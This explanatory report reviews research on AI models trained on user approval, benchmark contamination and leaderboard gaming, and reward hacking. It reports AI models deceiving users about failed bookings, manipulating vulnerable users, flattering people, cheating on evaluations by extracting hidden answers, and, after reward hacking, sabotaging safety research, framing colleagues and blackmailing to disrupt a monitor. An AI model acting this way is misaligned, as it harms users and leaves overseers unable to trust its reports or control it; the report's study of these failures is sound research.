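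OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it was so widespread. A model that misbehaved with only a few users would have been much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on users' feedback can produce such a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After every round, the researchers trained the model on this feedback and then collected new conversations. In the four settings, the simulated users talked about personal problems as they would to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to do something risky such as trying smoking, or asked about politics.

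When all users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking failed because of a technical error the user couldn't see, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of risky actions and agreed with political views, however extreme.

Few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging them to relapse, so the researchers made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable. Each user's description included hints about how dependent they were. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and appropriate advice to the rest.

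Training on users' approval favours a model that adapts its advice to what each user rewards. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable and reward encouragement, while the other 980 reward honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. A reviewer who reads 50 of these conversations at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

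Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the training. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. The tests presumably contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, making up as much as three-quarters of the data in some runs. This hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another model to screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped inventing successful bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance with questions about whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The screening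 model was worse at detecting this.

The main weakness of the experiment is that every user was simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm, so it can't show how many real people give such feedback. The experiment still shows that a developer can't rule out the danger just because most users give sensible feedback. The researchers also found harmful behaviour after training larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters.

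### Training for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience's approval instead of a user's thumbs-up. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second variant, which the table below uses, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

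El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles and had another AI model, GPT-4o, look for false or harmful content.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of falsehood | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
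| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths instead of 78. El and Zou also found that populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts increased in both models. In all, nine of the ten measures got worse.

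Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in 100. For sales and elections, the paper's summary pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another, whereas each row of the table describes a single run.

The rows don't show a fixed trade-off between honesty and success. Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Some of the harm may come from retraining itself, whatever the audience prefers. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help settle this, but El and Zou's main results compare the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

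The researchers checked one of the simulated gains with people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result of 55.9 per cent.

### Advice that people rate highly

The strongest evidence that approval can reward bad advice also comes from research with real people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 chatbots endorse what a user has done. On average, they did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the chatbots took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

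Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale.

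| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled AI or human | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

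People who had read flattering answers also apologised or admitted fault less often in their messages to the other person (50 per cent of messages, compared with 75 per cent). Neither a warmer tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated significantly changed the effect on their judgement. Many participants described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair.

In the imagined quarrels, flattery moved people away from the forum's verdict, which is a reasonable but imperfect standard of good judgement. The live chats are harder to interpret because some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so they measure the difference between endorsement and criticism, and part of the effect may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The researchers recorded what participants intended shortly after a single conversation, but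 did not follow up to see who made peace.

Companies prefer remedies based on longer-term measures. Bing judges changes partly by return visits, and OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Cheng's participants said they were more willing to return to the flattering adviser (last row of the table). If they act on that, return visits will favour flattery, as thumbs-up buttons do. To detect the damage, a measure would have to cover something outside the conversation, such as whether the quarrel ended.

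This is close to the case of the impulsive and reflective selves, except that the user may never come to regret the visit.

### Whether flattery can be trained down

Developers can reasonably defend training on approval because approval carries a lot of information. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, such as an answer that doesn't work. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising the proxy improved the true score over a long stretch before lowering it, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps the improvement. Even in the experiment on manipulation, the chatbot gave good advice to the 98 per cent of users who rewarded good advice.

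Flattery is also easier to measure than many other failures. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to count endorsements, after checking its judgements against people's. A developer can run such a count before every launch and use the result as another reward signal. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment also shows that a chatbot can stay critical throughout a conversation.

However, people rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and their stated willingness to return was 13 per cent higher in the first and third experiments. An honest update could therefore lose an ordinary A/B test to a flattering one. OpenAI's rule that it will block a launch despite good test results matters most in this situation, and following it would mean accepting lower ratings.

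A single score for flattery can also become a target. A model could learn to open with a mild criticism and then endorse the user anyway. Flattery can also be hidden in disagreement. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they did something wrong and gets the answer "You did what's right for you", which both contradicts and flatters them. Older tests would miss this because they checked only whether a model agreed with a stated claim. The experiment with vulnerable users is another reason for caution, because safety training improved the test scores but left most of the harm in place.

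The rates that Cheng and colleagues published in March 2026 are for GPT-4o and other models of roughly its generation. They are a good baseline for judging later chatbots, but they do not show whether OpenAI's new tests, or similar efforts elsewhere, have since reduced flattery.

### Usage targets and advertising

Companies have commercial reasons to train on users' reactions. The data are free, and Williams and colleagues point out that higher satisfaction and engagement also increase use of the product. They cite cases of developers who released a chatbot, collected users' feedback and retrained it, as the makers of recommender systems have long done.

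According to OpenAI's accounts, the company looked at usage patterns in the ChatGPT A/B test that helped it decide on the April launch. Neither account describes time spent or return visits as a reward in training, and neither mentions advertising. But choosing between versions by usage is also a form of optimisation, and in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, this kind of selection was enough to speed up changes in the audience.

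Advertising would give chatbot companies a reason to please advertisers as well as users. A company that earns money from sales has an incentive to make its chatbot recommend products, even when the user would be better off buying nothing. Of these studies, the sales experiment is the closest to that situation, and it found more false claims about products after training, though they remained rare. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act already covers such claims, since it prohibits deceptive sales practices. Flattery is harder to address under that law, because a chatbot that assures a user she was right to shout at her sister has made no false claim about a product. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a kind of harm that no regulation yet covers, and propose that regulators require companies to test for it before they release a model.

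## AI benchmarks and models taught to the test, 2019–2026

Developers publish a chatbot's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models, to show that it can do more than please its users. The goal is a model that does useful work, and the benchmark score is the proxy. Customers and investors read these scores, and developers use them to help decide whether a model is safe to release, which creates a lot of pressure to raise them.

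A model that can solve 60% of programming problems it has never seen could score well above 60% on a benchmark of such problems. Its training data may include some of the benchmark's problems and their solutions, which researchers call contamination. Its developer may have trained it on thousands of problems in the benchmark's style, so that it handles them better than ordinary programming. The developer may also have tested many versions and published only the highest score. Or the model may exploit the scorer, for instance by returning the answers the test program expects without computing them. The equivalents in schools are teachers who have seen the exam, drills in question formats, pupils who report only the best of several attempts, and altered answer sheets.

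### Rebuilding a test from scratch

One way to check for contamination and tuning is to build a new test the same way as the old one and run the same models on both. This works like the audit test in the school studies, with the advantage that nobody can change the group being tested.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new tests for two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had been tuning image-recognition programs on the same test pictures for almost ten years. For the new ImageNet test, the team took 10,000 pictures from a similar period from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The table shows the percentage of pictures that some of the programs labelled correctly.

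| Benchmark | Program | Old test | New test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |

Every program did worse on the new pictures. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet, which left two candidates: years of tuning to the old pictures, or harder new ones. If tuning were to blame, the later programs should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of adjustment on the same test. In fact they lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet the relationship was close to a straight line:

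new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues recovered the old scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of the new candidate pictures, so they attributed the lower scores on the new test to harder pictures.

The better programs lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates rose by a larger proportion. PNASNet's error rate rose from 17.1 to 27.8 per cent, an increase of 63 per cent, while AlexNet's rose by 29 per cent. The stable ranking is therefore stronger evidence than the size of the losses. It suggests that a decade of competition on one test had produced real progress, even though the scores overstated how well the programs would do on slightly different pictures.

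Language models learn from text collected across the web, which makes contamination much more likely. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a new version of GSM8k, a widely used set of word problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. They paid people to write new problems without AI, discarded any that a second person answered differently, and kept 1,205. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. People also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 and 4.1 on average).

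The worst models scored 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and those of the French company Mistral, did worse at almost every size. The scores of some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also fell substantially. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6, so some of them had probably memorised part of the test.

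The strongest models of the time lost little or no accuracy on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers. They doubt that cleaner training data explains the result, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models. Weaker models had learned some arithmetic too. Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

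### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena avoids a fixed list of questions. Visitors to the site type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. On its scale, which comes from chess, a model that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

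A 10-point lead on Chatbot Arena means a model wins 51.4 per cent of the time, and a 100-point lead means it wins 64 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison observes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

Fresh questions make it hard to memorise answers, but a company can still submit many versions of a model and keep the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images.

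Choosing the highest score also inflates the result through luck, even if all 27 versions are equally good. If the errors caused by the limited number of votes follow a bell curve, each score has a 97.4 per cent chance of being less than 1.95 standard errors too high, where a standard error is the typical size of such an error. The chance that all 27 scores fall below that level is 0.974 to the power of 27, or about one half. The highest score is therefore at least 1.95 standard errors too high about half the time. On average it is 2.0 standard errors too high, because it is occasionally much further off.

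How many points this is worth depends on the number of votes. The last two columns assume standard errors of 5 and 11 points.

| Equal versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess at 5 points | Excess at 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The larger standard error matches the result of a test that Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, ran on the site. They submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other companies' models (or versions of them) ranked between the two.

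LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts the gain from testing 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which fits the smaller standard error. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose to publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains, but these come from simulations and vary widely. Its text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, while its summary gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

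If luck raised the chosen version's score, the score drifts back to its true value as new votes come in, because those votes played no part in the choice. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena says its rules, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could run them.

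New votes do not correct for real differences in what voters like. Cohere's researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in the company's own tests, and one scored 1,097 while the other scored 1,059. LMArena thinks it is good if the site helps companies find their best models, but the version that wins votes is the best one only if voters prefer what users need. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well a model performs over a long and consequential task. Its evidence on this point is mostly the Singh paper, which did not measure persuasiveness. Still, people in experiments rated flattering advice more highly, and there is no obvious reason why visitors to the site would differ.

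The Llama 4 release raised a further problem, that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the two are the same, and cite a press report about Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in that release. If a company tunes one version for voters and releases another, even an accurate score doesn't measure the version people can use.

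Tuning to voters' tastes seems to work. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of data from the site and measured how often it beat a comparison model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions of the kind visitors ask. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that an AI model, not human voters, judges ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to the real leaderboard. Scores on the two correlate at 98.6 per cent across models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the gain would carry over, because training a model on one kind of question can break a correlation that held before.

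Large companies also have more of this data to train on. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models whose developers had released their weights (the internal settings) received 29.7 per cent in total. LMArena said an earlier draft undercounted open models and put their share at 40.9 per cent. In the revised paper, these models and the fully open-source ones together account for 38.6 per cent, so the two sides now roughly agree on the amount, but not on whether the policy is fair.

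### Faulty tests of programming

Programming benchmarks use a program instead of voters to check answers. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

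By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that the bug report did not mention. For example, one problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features that the bug report had not described. One bug report described a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

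The audit covered only problems that the model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 500 problems. If those 82 were impossible, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6 per cent. The best models were already close to that score, the highest they could be expected to reach without cheating.

The audit also found contamination. OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID.

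Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but flawed tests also make contamination matter more. When a test requires a function name that the problem never mentions, a model is nearly certain to fail unless it remembers the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to the release in which the unmentioned feature had first appeared. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it tested, but it found the same contamination in its own.

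Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported in July 2026 that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark about five months after it was made. AI agents reviewed the suspect tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review counted 200 as broken, while engineers who looked at the same tasks counted 249.

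The top score of 80.3 per cent looks odd given these figures. It means the model passed about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete repairs, but the engineers chose this as the main fault in only about 69. The model must therefore also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, such as tests that check for something the instructions leave out. It may have guessed well on some of these and memorised the solutions to others, although OpenAI had found contamination to be much rarer in this benchmark.

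### When a model cheats on its test

The faults in the two programming benchmarks came from the people who built them. A model can also look for faults by itself, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result without solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

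An invented example shows why the treatment of cheating matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent, and the tasks are too long to fall within its time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives four out of seven, or 57 per cent. Both of these higher rates put the tasks within its time horizon. The three methods gave the following results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

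| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is almost seven working weeks.

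METR wanted to know how well the model would do if it couldn't cheat. In the invented example, it might then have solved none of the three remaining tasks, or all of them, so its honest success rate lies between 40 and 70 per cent. Counting cheating as failure is probably closer to the truth if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and too harsh if it cheats because cheating is quicker. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model cheats on a typical selection of tasks, which is doubtful. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure is also an extrapolation, since the tasks take people a day at most.

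METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, since a company that can catch such behaviour would probably also catch worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if later models appeared to cheat much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

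### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that cheats on a test has usually learned to do so in training, where a program checks its work and rewards a pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. It makes test scores unreliable, and it could also change how the model behaves elsewhere, much as a pupil who gets away with copying might become less honest in general.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its own models had learned to exploit the scorer in the company's real programming exercises and then misbehaved on unrelated tests, an experiment described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developer's aims. An earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features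 Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found a narrower effect. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not malicious in general.

Golechha and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment on four openly available models, two from the Olmo family and two from GPT-OSS. In one version, the instructions described ways to cheat and told the models not to use them, but all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles about cheating, and only the Olmo models then learned to cheat.

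They then ran six tests of wider misbehaviour. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager breaks the rules, which gives it a reason to invent a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. The table shows some of the runs with the most misbehaviour.

| Model and version of the experiment | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor |
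|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, articles, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, articles, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, articles, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

One test accounts for most of the highest average, since 65 per cent on one of six tests contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when trained without any opportunity to cheat, so learning to cheat explains only part of its figure. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the four, hardly changed when it learned from the instructions. The researchers concluded that cheating appeared consistently but wider misbehaviour did not.

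Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Misbehaviour on other tests rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat, at about the time it learned to do so.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, removed the effect. One version of the instructions included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for other misbehaviour were about the same as those of models that had not learned to cheat. The likely explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to ignore what people want, while a model with permission learns only how to pass the tests. Jose and Stastny report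 that this method was also the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's experiment.

The remedy doesn't always work. The British team saw no measurable benefit, perhaps because its models had less misbehaviour to remove, and a separate Anthropic study found that longer training weakened the effect in some cases. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide wider misbehaviour, so a model may pass the usual tests but misbehave in contexts they don't cover. The model also keeps cheating, so the remedy doesn't make its scores more accurate. Closing the loopholes in the exercises would deal with both the wider misbehaviour and the inaccurate scores, if developers could find every loophole.

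Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model then approved of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Its stated beliefs were a poor guide to how later training would change it, and a developer who relied on them would have thought the precaution had worked.

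All these replications used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers arranged for the models to find the shortcuts. The results make it plausible that cheating on tests can spread to other behaviour, but do not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Large gains and small ones

Small differences in benchmark scores are less informative than large ones. The six-month improvement on SWE-bench Verified, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, amounts to 30 problems. The audit found 82 flawed problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that should have been almost impossible. Flawed problems and memorised answers could therefore account for the entire gain. Even without these faults, a score near 80 per cent on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, if the problems are a sample of a larger set.

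Broken tasks cannot explain all of the rise on SWE-bench Pro. The score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, or about 417 more tasks passed. Even if the early model had passed none of the 249 tasks that engineers judged broken and the later model had passed them all, the later model would still have passed about 168 more of the sound tasks. Unless contamination was much more common than OpenAI found, models had become considerably better at this kind of programming.

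A model can get better at this kind of programming without becoming more useful. The rebuilt tests checked only whether a score carried over to new questions of the same type, so the arithmetic test can't show whether a model would help an accountant. OpenAI notes that people wrote the original fault reports as part of long discussions with colleagues. The benchmark leaves out those discussions and scores only what a program can check, so a model gets no credit for asking sensible questions or writing code that others can easily maintain.

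Private tests written and graded by experts would measure more of this. OpenAI has one, GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the whole solution. Such tests are hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues had to send out their unpublished arithmetic problems this way, and kept some in reserve in case the others leaked. Expert grading is also slow and expensive, and it again relies on a person's judgement. Trained reviewers should be harder to win over than casual website visitors, but a developer who trains a model to please such reviewers is still training it for approval.
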